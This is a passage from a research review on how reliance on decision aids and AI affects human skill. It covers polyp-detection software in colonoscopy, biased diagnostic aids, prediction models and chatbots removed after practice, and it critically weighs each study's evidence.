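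Planting enough targets could also add substantially to radiologists' work. The 50 extra images in the first experiment raised the share with a T from 10% to 25%. To reach 25% in breast screening, where about four women in 1,000 have cancer, a clinic would have to add about 330 planted cancers to every 1,000 real examinations, giving its radiologists a third more to read. Fewer might be enough, but the experiments don't establish how few. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not lead to more cancers being detected than having two people screen each image.

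Misleading people about their performance takes less time. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that false feedback can reduce the effect. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people were told they had missed more targets than they had. In one mammography task, this made people too ready to report cancer. A clinic that tried it would deceive its radiologists and might recall more healthy women for tests.

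Telling people how accurate the aid is is not a reliable remedy either. In *Increasing transparency of computer-aided detection impairs decision-making in visual search*, people searched 200 mammograms, 12 of which showed a cancer, and those who were told how accurate their aid was made worse decisions.

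## Colonoscopy and accounting after the aid is removed

The mammography studies measured how well people read images with an aid, not how well they read them alone after months of using one. Researchers have studied the latter in colonoscopy. In this procedure, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel and inspects the lining while pulling the camera back out, looking mainly for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Many clinics now use software that analyses the live video and marks anything that looks like a polyp (a growth of any kind).

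The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Higher rates are associated with fewer later cancers among the doctor's patients. But the rate also depends on the patients, because a doctor whose patients have fewer adenomas will find fewer, however carefully she looks.

### Nineteen doctors in Poland

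In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced AI in late 2021. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 28 years of experience.

The centres were taking part in a trial that switched the AI software on automatically on some dates and kept it off on others, so doctors could not choose which patients to examine with it. The researchers left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after AI was introduced, to give the doctors time to get used to it.

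| Unaided colonoscopies | Before AI (795) | After AI (648) |
|---|---|---|
| At least one adenoma found | 28.4% (226) | 22.4% (145) |
| Adenomas per colonoscopy | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Adenomas per patient with any | 1.91 | 1.92 |
| Advanced adenomas per colonoscopy | 0.062 | 0.063 |
| Cancer found | 0.8% (6) | 1.2% (8) |

The detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The adjusted odds ratio was 0.69, so the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower after AI was introduced. At that ratio, a doctor whose detection rate started at 28.4% would fall to about 21.5%.

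None of the other measures changed significantly. Doctors found as many advanced adenomas and cancers as before, which is reassuring because these matter most to patients. But such findings are rare, and the interval for advanced adenomas includes a fall of nearly half.

Assigning AI by date makes it reasonable to compare aided and unaided colonoscopies from the same weeks, but it does not help with the study's main comparison, between one season and the next. All four centres introduced AI within three weeks of each other, so any other change that winter could look like an effect of AI.

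### What else changed that winter

Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on January 1, 2022. The centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study, with and without AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Patients from the waiting list may have been less likely to have adenomas. Doctors may also have hurried, although the suspension freed some of their time. The researchers could not check this because they had no data on withdrawal time, the time a doctor spends inspecting the bowel on the way out.

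The patients differed somewhat between the two periods. Their median age fell from 62 to 59, which should lower the detection rate, and the share of men rose from 38% to 45%, which should raise it. Adjusting for age group and sex barely changed the odds ratio, so these differences do not explain the fall. But the adjustment could cover only what the centres had recorded, and the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for 35% of patients before AI and 40% after.

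In the commentary *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Stanford gastroenterologist Zhou (2025) objects that the article does not explain in detail how the researchers selected patients. In the first period, the centres contributed 197, 198, 199 and 201 colonoscopies, which is a surprising coincidence if each centre counted every eligible patient over three months.

| Centre | Before AI | After AI |
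|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% (58 of 197) | 21.0% (33 of 157) |
| 2 | 21.7% (43 of 198) | 20.9% (23 of 110) |
| 3 | 39.7% (79 of 199) | 27.6% (53 of 192) |
| 4 | 22.9% (46 of 201) | 19.0% (36 of 189) |

Most of the fall occurred at the two centres that started with the highest rates. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, because a centre that had an unusually good autumn will tend to do worse the next season even if nothing has changed. The five women's rate also fell much more than the fourteen men's, from 37.5% to 22.4% compared with 25.2% to 22.4%, and the men's fall could easily be chance. If using AI generally weakens doctors' unaided detection, it is hard to see why it would mostly affect these five.

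The statistical model allowed each doctor a different starting rate but estimated one average effect of AI for all doctors. Because a few doctors account for so much of the change, the interval from 1.6 to 10.5 probably understates the uncertainty about the effect on other doctors.

### Lost ability or less effort

On days with AI in the second period, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients (186 of 734). That is also below the 28.4% they had found before they had any AI. An earlier trial of the same software had raised detection by about a fifth, so if nothing else had changed, they should have reached about 34% with it. The possible explanations predict different results for the days with AI:

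| Explanation | Unaided days | Days with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors tried less hard only when AI was off | Below 28% | About 34% |
| Doctors became worse at searching, with or without AI | Below 28% | Below 34% |
| Patients had fewer adenomas, or doctors hurried | Below 28% | Below 34% |
| Observed | 22.4% | 25.3% |

The low detection rate on days with AI, 25%, counts against the idea that doctors slackened only when the software was off. But if that idea were right and AI did little for doctors this experienced, the rate on those days would be about 28%, and the difference could be due to chance. The rates don't show whether doctors searched less well or their patients changed, because either would lower detection on days with and without AI.

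Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who rely on AI become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they decide without it. That describes a loss of effort rather than ability, although the study's title refers to "deskilling". The Polish doctors took no test that could distinguish the two, such as looking for adenomas in recorded videos with a prize for the highest score. In such a test, doctors who had only stopped trying would do as well as before, while those who had lost ability would still miss adenomas.

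Lack of practice is an unlikely cause, because the doctors had decades of experience and did nearly as many unaided colonoscopies in the second period (648) as in the first (795). The second figure doesn't include any unaided colonoscopies among the excluded first 100 at each centre.

Doctors' search habits could change faster than their ability to recognise polyps. In a letter about the study, Levartovsky and Kopylov cite an eye-tracking experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less over the image when AI was on. They worry that doctors come to look for the software's marks instead of polyps. If doctors kept that habit when working without AI, their detection would fall even though they could still recognise an adenoma. However, the experiment measured eye movements only while the software was running.

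Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) were less concerned about the result in a second letter, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, which shares the study's title. They argue that doctors may be moving their attention to other parts of the job, such as exposing the whole lining of the bowel or deciding which growths matter. They call this "skill reallocation" and consider it unsafe only if hospitals let the unaided skill disappear. This is plausible, but the study has no sign of it. Doctors who had become better at exposing the lining should have found more adenomas, but they found fewer.

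In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori described their work as hypothesis-generating and called for trials to test whether the effect is real. They agreed with Levartovsky and Kopylov that the loss might be greater for sessile serrated lesions, which are flat and harder to see. The study's detection rate did not include these lesions.

### Contrary results from Norway and Japan

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, ran something closer to a withdrawal test. Thirteen doctors at three Norwegian clinics worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again, doing 5,013 colonoscopies in all. Yuichi Mori of the University of Oslo worked on both this study and the Polish one. The researchers counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp that she judged to be at least 5 mm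 across:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither the less experienced group nor the experienced group was significantly better or worse after losing it than before using it. Among the experienced doctors, three had lower rates at the end and three had higher rates.

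The result is good news, but it does not rule out a loss. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio after AI was 0.93, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The lower end would be a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The less experienced doctors had up to two years of additional practice by the last phase, which should have improved their detection and could have hidden some harm from the aid. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in that phase. (A small study of trainees, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that those who had learned with AI did better in later colonoscopies.)

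Pedersen and colleagues point to timing as a reason for the different results. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped altogether, so a temporary effect could have appeared in Poland and faded in Norway. A habit of waiting for the software's marks might well fade this way. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegians may never have depended on the software. It did not improve their detection, and some doctors found its sound signal disturbing. The Norwegian measure also excluded polyps under 5 mm, so it would not show whether doctors had begun to miss the smallest ones.

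*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed one hospital in Japan for three years. The hospital had AI in half of its endoscopy rooms, so doctors worked both with and without it. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), the analysis covered 53 doctors and 4,712 colonoscopies. Doctors who had a detection rate of at least 25% before AI was introduced continued to improve in their unaided work, while the unaided performance of those who had started lower did not change.

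Over three years, doctors could have improved through ordinary experience, which could have masked a loss of skill, and the hospital had no comparison group that never used AI. The research team also included developers of the software, as an accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, acknowledges. The editorial wrongly says that the decline in Poland was found especially among less experienced doctors, when all the Polish doctors were highly experienced.

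Researchers also disagree about what the Japanese doctors found. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, noticed that doctors detected 31 invasive cancers without AI and 16 with it, and suggested that the software distracts doctors with trivial growths. Okumura's *Reply to Henry and East* argues that the cancers averaged about 2 cm across, too large for AI to make much difference, and that the two groups of patients probably differed in ways the researchers had not measured. Okumura may be right, but such differences could have affected the study's other results too.

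By late 2026, one study had found a decline and two had not. The October 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of clinical deskilling only in the Polish study.

### A lower baseline in trials of AI

If the Polish decline is real, it also affects how to read trials that report a benefit from AI. After AI was introduced, the detection rate was 22.4% without it and 25.3% with it, both below the earlier 28.4%. Someone who saw only the two later rates would conclude that the software helped. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that many randomised trials may have overstated the benefit of AI because doctors in the unaided groups had been using it on other days. Zhou replies that this is hard to support without checking, in each trial, whether those doctors had used AI.

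A large American study avoids the problem by randomising whole hospitals. *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*, in GI & Hepatology News, reports that 42 facilities for military veterans received the software and 97 did not. Adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the facilities with AI and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the others. Doctors at the comparison hospitals did not receive AI from the study, so exposure to the study's devices can't have lowered their detection rate.

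The researchers could not tell which colonoscopies at the AI facilities had used the software. Some doctors there may have become worse at working without it. But most of those who answered a survey said they used it in more than 80% of screening and surveillance colonoscopies, so a modest loss in the remainder would have little effect on the average. A hospital that uses AI nearly all the time can benefit even if its doctors' unaided skill declines, as long as the software rarely fails.

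### How experts might lose skill without noticing

Macnamara and colleagues proposed a mechanism for such a loss a year before the Polish results appeared. Their argument has several steps, and the evidence for them varies:

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| People get worse at skills they stop using, especially mental ones | Research on skill decay, without AI |
| People can stop using part of a skill while still doing the job | Pilots who flew mostly on autopilot |
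| An AI assistant does some of the recognising and judging, so its user practises these less | Indirect: doctors' eyes travelled less with AI on |
| The user becomes worse at working alone | A decline in Poland, none found in Norway or Japan |
| The user does not notice | Untested in these colonoscopy studies |

The decline among the Polish doctors doesn't fit the disuse argument especially well, since it came within months and they were still doing plenty of unaided work. If disuse were the cause, we would expect a slower loss, and a larger one in people who rarely work without the aid.

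The last step depends on the difference between giving up a task and doing it with help. A surgeon who has not operated for five years knows she is out of practice, but one who operates successfully every week with an AI assistant may never consider whether she could still choose the technique or find her way through difficult anatomy without it.

Colonoscopists would have trouble noticing a drop in their own detection rate because the numbers are small. The Polish doctors averaged about 34 unaided colonoscopies each in the second period, which lasted three months. At the earlier detection rate, a doctor would have found adenomas in about ten of those patients, and at the later rate in about eight. One clinician told The Hospitalist that his rate might vary by 8% or more by chance in so small a sample.

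*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) cites a survey in which 77% of US physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI. Doctors who worry about this may still not know whether it has happened to them. Researchers could test whether doctors notice a loss of skill by asking them to estimate their own unaided detection rates and comparing the estimates with their records.

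Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals track performance with and without AI separately, which would catch a decline that doctors can't see. They also recommend regular periods of work with the AI off, much as US regulators advise pilots to fly by hand. The Polish centres were in effect already doing this, because AI was off for nearly half of the colonoscopies in the second period. If the decline there was real, unaided days alone did not prevent it. Doctors might also need to know how many adenomas they missed on those days, which a colonoscopy doesn't show.

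### Accountants after more than a decade

A 2018 study by Tapani Rinta-Kahila, an information-systems researcher in Helsinki, and colleagues covered a much longer period than three months. The accountants in the study had used a conventional automated accounting system, without AI, continuously for more than ten years. According to Lenharo, when they lost the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

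Low effort is a much less likely explanation for the accountants' results than for those of the Polish doctors, who still knew how to do a colonoscopy. Concentrating harder does not help an accountant who can't remember how to do the task. The accountants had also gone much longer without practice. Their case is therefore closer than the Polish one to what Macnamara and colleagues describe, in which people keep the same job for years while a machine does part of it, and the gap in their skills becomes apparent when the machine is gone.

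The case does not show how quickly the accountants forgot, because they could have lost the skill in the first year or the tenth. Nor does it show that AI would have the same effect on doctors. Forgetting the steps of a procedure is different from becoming worse at spotting a faint growth on a moving image, and a doctor who uses polyp-detection software still has to steer the camera and look at the screen. A closer comparison would be a hospital whose doctors had relied on software to find polyps for ten years, with hardly any unaided days, and then had to work without it.

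## Prediction aids that are switched off or biased

The Polish doctors could already find adenomas before they started using the software. For people new to a task, the risk is instead that they learn less when they use an aid. A comparison group that learns without the aid is easier to arrange with a made-up task than in a hospital.

### An investment puzzle

Bauer, Nofer and colleagues (2022), in *The Effects of Discontinuing Machine Learning Decision Support*, had 291 people in Britain choose between a stock and a bond 60 times, for small cash rewards. The bond always paid two units, while the stock paid four if the market was high and nothing if it was low. Before each choice, participants saw four fictional experts' predictions of the market's state, and afterwards they learned the actual state.

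The choices came in twelve blocks of five. Each block had a good or a bad economy, and participants learned which only when the block ended. In a good economy, Expert 1 was right 80% of the time and Expert 2 only 50%, and in a bad one these rates were reversed. The other two experts were right 65% or 38% of the time. Participants knew that there was a fixed pattern and that working it out would earn them money.

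During the first six blocks, 149 randomly chosen participants also saw predictions from a real machine-learning model that was right about 85% of the time. Then the predictions stopped without warning. The other 142 participants never saw them.

| Group | Better choice, first six blocks | Better choice, last six blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions, then none | 71.7% | 61.9% |
| No predictions | 60.2% | 65.1% |

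The model helped people while they had it, although they would have scored about 85% by copying it. Once they lost it, they scored 3.2 percentage points lower than people who had never had it, or about one choice in 30. Over all 60 choices, they still scored higher than those people. At these rates, a firm would have to do without the aid nearly four-fifths of the time before the loss outweighed the gain.

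That calculation assumes that mistakes do as much harm with the aid as without it, which may not be true. Bauer and colleagues point out that a model tends to fail when the conditions it learned from have changed. A firm then depends on its employees' judgement until it has enough new data to retrain the model.

The aided group learned about as much in six blocks with the model as unaided participants learned in two or three. It made the better choice 61% of the time in its first block without the model, while unaided participants did so 56% of the time in their first block, 59% in their third and 63% in their fourth.

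However, there was not much to learn. Someone who always followed Expert 1 would be right 65% of the time, the same as the unaided group's average in the last six blocks. To do much better, people had to work out from earlier choices in the block whether the economy was good or bad. A job with more to learn could produce a larger gap.

The gap was about five points in the first two blocks after the predictions stopped, and between one and four points after that. Bauer and colleagues conclude that the aided group caught up, but its own scores did not rise significantly over those blocks. Their main tests also seem to treat every choice as separate evidence, although each person made 30 of them in each half, so the results are less certain than they look. (Researchers have used much the same design to study what happens when people lose a chatbot.)

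### Seeing the aid fail early

Bauer and colleagues suspected that people learned less because they trusted the model blindly. Over the aided blocks, participants overruled the predictions less often and got no better at spotting the wrong ones.

The researchers tested the idea by comparing the 12% of the aided group for whom the model's first prediction happened to be wrong with the rest of that group. Those who saw the early error overruled 26% of the later predictions, compared with 20% for the rest, although the model was equally accurate for both. After losing the model, they made the better choice 65.4% of the time, about the same as people who had never had it. The rest of the aided group did so 61.4% of the time.

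This fits the explanation, since somebody who doubts the model has a reason to study the experts. But the 12% is only 18 of 149 people, and the difference between 65.4% and 61.4% misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, though the paper calls it significant. The result is weak evidence that showing new users a few of an aid's failures would protect their learning, though doing so would take little effort.

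### Picking up an aid's mistake

An aid can also teach people a wrong rule. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) asked people to diagnose an invented disease from pictures of tissue, each a grid of 2,500 dark and light cells. Half the participants learned that more dark cells than light meant disease, and the other half learned the opposite. The task was easy for people without an aid, who misjudged about 6% of the samples with 40% dark cells and fewer of the others.

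The simulated aid labelled every sample "positive" or "negative". It was wrong on every sample with 40% dark cells and right on the rest. The 40% samples made up ten of the 60 in the first two experiments and ten of the 40 in the third. The table shows how often people misjudged the 40% samples.

| Experiment | People | With the aid | People who had not used the aid | Alone after using the aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
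| 1 | 169 | 22% | 7% | Not tested |
| 2 | 199 | 35% | 5–6% | 18% |
| 3 | 197 | 37% | 7% | 33% |

In Experiment 2, people repeated the aid's error about half as often once they worked without the aid, but in Experiment 3 they repeated it almost as often as before. They still got at least 95% of the other clear-cut samples right, so they had not become careless or forgotten the task. People varied widely, and the averages probably combine some who repeated the error nearly every time with many who never did.

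The error also spread to new cases. Some samples in the unaided phase had equal numbers of dark and light cells, so neither answer was correct. In Experiment 3, people who had used the aid gave the answer that matched its bias on 74% of these samples, compared with 53% for people who had not used it yet.

Vicente and Matute consider whether people were slow to start paying attention again or had learned a new rule from the labels. If attention were the problem, the errors should have faded as people continued without the aid, but in Experiment 3 they did not. Slowness to pay attention also doesn't explain why people favoured one answer on the evenly split samples. For someone who had learned that dark cells meant disease, the aid's labels fitted the rule that a sample is positive if more than about a third of its cells are dark. Anyone who adopted this rule would repeat the aid's error and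 also call the evenly split samples positive.

These participants had learned a correct rule and drifted away from it, whereas Bauer's participants had not learned one. This mis-skilling suggests that teaching people to do a task before giving them an aid may not be enough to protect them. Vicente and Matute expected unaided practice to help, so half the participants in Experiment 3 judged 40 samples alone before they got the aid. With the aid, this half then misjudged 37% of the critical samples, the same as people who had used it from the start. In that experiment, 81% of participants said they had noticed that the aid made mistakes.

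These experiments show carry-over only to the same kind of picture a few minutes later. The unaided phase came straight after the aided one, although Vicente and Matute write that the influence lasts "in the long term". A doctor would also know more about a real disease and might eventually find out which diagnoses were wrong.

Two other studies make it less likely the result is a fluke. *Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning* (Vicente, Matute and colleagues, 2025) again found that people made more errors on cases where the aid was wrong, both while using it and afterwards. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2025) used a different task, in which people judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad. Working with a biased AI increased people's own bias, even though they answered before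 seeing the AI's answer.

### Warning people about errors

In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) repeated the tissue task with different messages at the start. In Experiment 1, some participants read that 20% of the aid's recommendations were wrong, and others that 80% were correct. In Experiments 2 and 3, the warning was only that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The table again shows errors on the samples the aid got wrong or, for people without an aid, on the same kind of sample.

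| Experiment | Message | First phase, with the aid | Second phase, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% wrong | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | 80% correct | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | No figure | 29% | 19% |
| 2 | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| 2 | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3 | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | General warning, never aided | 4% (no aid) | 6% |

The averages fit the claim in the article's summary that stressing the aid's errors worked better than stressing its accuracy, but the "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups did not differ significantly. The only reliable difference between groups in Experiment 1 was between "20% wrong" and no figure, and it appeared only in the later part of the aided phase.

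The evidence for the general warning is better. The warning significantly reduced errors in Experiment 2. In Experiment 3, it made no significant difference while people had the aid, and aided participants made far more errors than unaided ones whether or not they had read it. Once everyone was working alone, the unwarned group still made significantly more errors than people who had never had the aid. The warned group did not, but it also did not differ significantly from the unwarned group. Together, the two experiments suggest that a general warning reduces the errors people make after the aid is removed from about 26% of these samples to about 14%.

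Part of the difficulty is that people already knew the aid could be wrong. In Experiment 3, those who noticed errors estimated the aid's error rate at about 20% on average, with or without the warning, which was close to the true rate of 17%. But people who know how often an aid is wrong still don't know which labels to doubt. A warning about samples with 40% dark cells would probably work much better, but a developer who knew about that flaw could fix it.

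### False positives and false negatives

In Experiments 2 and 3, the aid's error was a false positive (calling healthy tissue diseased) for half the aided participants and a false negative for the other half. Vicente and Matute expected people to be warier of false negatives, because missing a disease is usually worse than a false alarm. Participants followed the false positives somewhat more often, but the difference was not significant in either experiment, though it came close in Experiment 3. The researchers suggest that laypeople judging an invented disease may not have cared which mistake they made.

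In the letter search, by contrast, people usually caught more of the aid's false alarms than its misses, most likely because checking a false box takes much less work than finding a missed letter. In the tissue task, checking either a "positive" or a "negative" label requires the same examination of the same cells.

The tissue aid also labels every sample, so people who repeat either kind of error are complying with a label. In the experiments by Matzen and colleagues, people who missed an unmarked T were relying on the absence of a mark. Researchers could test this explanation by making the disease visible in only a few of the 2,500 cells and having the aid circle them. If the explanation is right, false negatives should then become harder to catch than false positives.

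### Aids that make human mistakes

Whether people accept an aid's wrong advice may also depend on how human its errors seem. *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines* (Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi, 2022) studied this with 901 participants. The first 305 answered questions without an aid, to establish which ones people find hard. They judged whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, whether a speed dater wanted a second date, or whether the person in a photograph was over 21.

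The other 596 used simulated aids that were equally accurate within each comparison but wrong on different questions. Participants answered, saw the aid's advice and answered again.

| Questions the aid got wrong | First answer differed from the aid's | Switched when it differed | Switched, as a share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those people find hard | 26% | 43% | 11% |
| Random ones | 44% | 31% | 14% |
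| Those people find easy | 57% | 26% | 15% |

People were much more willing to take advice that contradicted their own answer when it came from the aid that made human-like errors. They also rated this aid as more useful, accurate and predictable than the one that failed on easy questions. When an aid classifies a middle-aged face as under 21, people stop finding it credible and then ignore it on the hard questions where it could help.

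Even so, the aid that failed on easy questions changed more answers overall, because it disagreed with people more than twice as often. It also improved their accuracy slightly more, though the difference was only just significant. These results support building aids that are strong where people are weak, as developers often try to do, but also show that people waste much of the benefit.

When the aid made human-like errors, people accepted more of both its good and bad advice, and were no better at telling them apart. Since the researchers never took the aid away, the experiment does not show whether people also learn human-like errors more readily. That seems plausible, because people are least likely to notice a mistake on a question they find hard. Vicente and Matute's aid erred on the samples that people found hardest, so a direct test would compare it with one that errs on samples with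 80% dark cells.

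## Arithmetic, reading and logic puzzles after a chatbot is removed

The people in the investment puzzle made every choice themselves even before they lost the model that predicted the market, whereas a chatbot can do the whole task for its user. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran three randomised experiments with 1,222 people to test the effect of removing a chatbot after about ten minutes. They measured how many problems people then solved alone and whether they persisted or gave up.

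### Twelve fractions with help and three without

In the first experiment, 354 people in the US worked through 15 fraction problems online for a flat $2.60. The early problems took one step, such as 5/6 − 1/3, and later ones took up to three. For the first 12, 191 randomly chosen people had GPT-5, an OpenAI model, in a sidebar. The researchers had given it each problem and its solution in advance, so a user could get the answer just by typing "answer?". The other 163 worked alone. The researchers then removed the chatbot, and everyone did the same three final problems. Anyone could skip a problem without penalty.

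The table shows how people did on the final three problems in this experiment and the next two. The last column, calculated from the other figures, leaves out skipped problems.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved (AI group vs. controls) | Skipped | Solved, of those attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: fractions | 307 | 57% vs. 73% | 20% vs. 11% | 71% vs. 82% |
| 2: fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71% vs. 77% | 10% vs. 7% | 79% vs. 83% |
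| 3: reading | 168 | 76% vs. 89% | 8% vs. 1% | 83% vs. 90% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. The researchers excluded anyone who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. Controls who couldn't do fractions fell below that limit, but equally weak people in the AI group could pass by copying the chatbot's answers. The exclusions removed 41 of the 163 controls (25%) but only six of the 191 people in the AI group (3%).

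If the groups started out equally able, about 42 people in the AI group would not have remained in the study had they been controls. If those 42 solved 10% of the final problems and the other 143 solved 73%, the same as the controls, the AI group would average 59% even with no effect from the chatbot on anybody. That is close to the group's actual average of 57%.

Liu and colleagues designed the second experiment to avoid this problem. The 667 new participants first worked alone on three one-step problems. The researchers excluded anyone who solved none of them or failed the attention check, which removed about 12% of the AI group and 13% of the controls. The controls also had a sidebar, which showed worked solutions to the three opening problems and disappeared when the AI group lost the chatbot.

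The gap in problems solved shrank from 16 points to six, or about one fewer solved problem for every five or six people. The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. Among people who had solved all three opening problems, the gap in problems solved was still seven points (78% against 85%), so people who were weak at fractions do not account for all of it.

The second experiment is therefore the better guide to the size of the effect, but it is also flawed. Its instructions strongly encouraged the controls to use pen and paper and take their time, and gave the AI group no such advice. Controls who had already written out their working may have had an advantage on the final problems that was unrelated to the chatbot.

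### The same loss in a second task

The third experiment tested reading comprehension. Each question gave two short texts on a subject such as bus lanes or esports, and people chose which of four statements one author would most likely make about the other's argument. The 201 participants answered one question alone, then five with GPT-5 or with a panel of reading tips, then three with neither. Excluding people who got the opening question wrong or failed the attention check left 85 in the AI group and 83 controls.

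The AI group's solve rate on the final questions was 13 percentage points lower. The group also skipped more questions, though "skipping" included any answer given in under five seconds, which is too little time to read the texts. Because slightly more people had dropped out of the AI group, the researchers repeated the comparison without that group's two lowest scorers and still found a gap of 11 points.

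A similar loss appeared in both arithmetic and reading, so the result is less likely to be peculiar to fractions. Every test used the same kind of problem as the practice, and one of the three final fraction problems was an exact repeat. The experiments therefore measured only near transfer, within sessions of 13 to 15 minutes, and do not show whether using a chatbot for one task makes people worse at another.

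### Giving up and getting it wrong

The share of problems solved counts a skipped problem as a wrong one, so the two main measures overlap. *Persistence Study Results*, the web page of a volunteer rerun of the fraction experiment, lists skips separately for that reason. In all three experiments, people who had lost the chatbot still solved a smaller share of the problems they tried, so giving up explains only part of their lower scores. The real difference may be larger, since people tend to skip problems they would have got wrong.

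A higher skip rate can reflect weaker skill, weaker motivation or both. Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a measure of motivation independent of ability, because wrong answers carried no penalty. But someone who has forgotten how to divide fractions has more reason to skip than someone who remembers. The study also paid the same for a blank as for a right answer, so skipping saved time without reducing pay.

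### Asking for answers or for hints

At the end of the second experiment, participants in the AI group reported how they had used the chatbot. The opening scores below are approximate because they are calculated from the reported changes between the opening and final problems.

| Reported use | Share of AI group | Opening problems solved | Final problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly to get answers | 61% | 75% | 65% |
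| For hints or clarification | 27% | 71% | 76% |
| Not at all | 12% | 78% | 89% |
| Controls | – | 76% | 77% |

People who asked for answers did worst on the final problems and also skipped the most, at 13%. Those who asked for hints did about as well as the controls. Participants chose what to ask for, so these results don't show that hints are safe or that answers are harmful. A person who finds fractions tedious may ask for answers while the chatbot is there and skip problems once it is gone, and might have skipped them even without having used it.

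The groups had similar scores on the opening problems, but three easy sums are a poor measure of how willing people are to work. People who had the chatbot but never used it practised without AI, just as the controls did, yet they scored 12 percentage points higher on the final problems. Most of that gap must come from the kind of person who chooses to ignore a chatbot. A similar difference in character could account for the whole 11-point gap between people who asked for hints and people who asked for answers.

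Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Against Deskilling*, came closer to a randomised test. They gave 704 people in Britain ten fraction problems to practise and six new ones to solve alone. The assistant offered guidance by default and gave the full answer only to people who asked for it. After each practice problem, some participants saw a short description of how they had just used the assistant and what that meant for their practice.

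This feedback roughly halved the odds of asking for a full answer. In the final test, people who had practised with the assistant and the feedback solved 67% of the problems, compared with 62% for those who had only the assistant and 65% for those who had no AI. The benefit over the assistant alone only narrowly passed the planned one-sided test, and it brought people about level with those who had practised without AI. The feedback also prompted people to think about what they understood, which may have helped them whether or not they asked for fewer answers.

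Another group lost points, which had no cash value, for asking for more help. They used the assistant on fewer problems but did not do better in the test (58%). When they did use it, they still usually asked for the full answer. Using an assistant less does not seem to help much if people mainly cut back on guidance.

Access to the assistant did not significantly lower test scores in this experiment, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a loss as large as the one in Liu's second experiment. Maier and colleagues note that fewer than 40% of the people with the assistant alone ever asked for a full answer. They had also told participants beforehand that the test would be unaided, which gave them a reason to practise.

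A chatbot that gives hints can also teach. In *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues, 2026), people tried two mathematics problems and discussed each with a tutor built on GPT-5.2, which gave hints and feedback instead of solutions. They later solved 59% of matching problems alone, compared with 42% for people who had no tutor. The people without a tutor got no feedback, and no group received plain answers, so the experiment shows that this tutor was better than no teaching, but not whether hints are better than answers. Also, only 315 of the 614 recruits passed the researchers' checks.

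### Logic puzzles and the price of help

Unlike Liu's participants, who could have as much free help as they wanted, those in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) had to pay for it. Their task was to put six objects in the only order that satisfied five clues. They worked alone for about eight minutes, then with or without an aid for 20 minutes, then alone again. Sessions typically took 56 minutes.

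The aid was a button rather than a chatbot, and each click revealed the correct position of one randomly chosen object. A solved puzzle earned one point, and each click cost either 0.1 or 0.18 points (about 1.5 or 2.7 cents).

| Group | People | Average requests | Gain in correctly placed objects per minute | Time per puzzle at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 42 | – | 1.95 | 92 seconds |
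| Aid at 0.18 points | 39 | 3.3 | 1.66 | 87 seconds |
| Aid at 0.1 points | 43 | 6.7 | 1.32 | 112 seconds |

People asked for help twice as often when it was cheaper, and the group with the cheaper aid improved less than the group with no aid. Both differences are uncertain because they passed only a lenient statistical test (one-sided, at the 10% level). About 40% of the people who had the aid never used it, which would have diluted any effect. The clearest result is that the group with the cheaper aid was slower at the end than the other two groups, though no less accurate.

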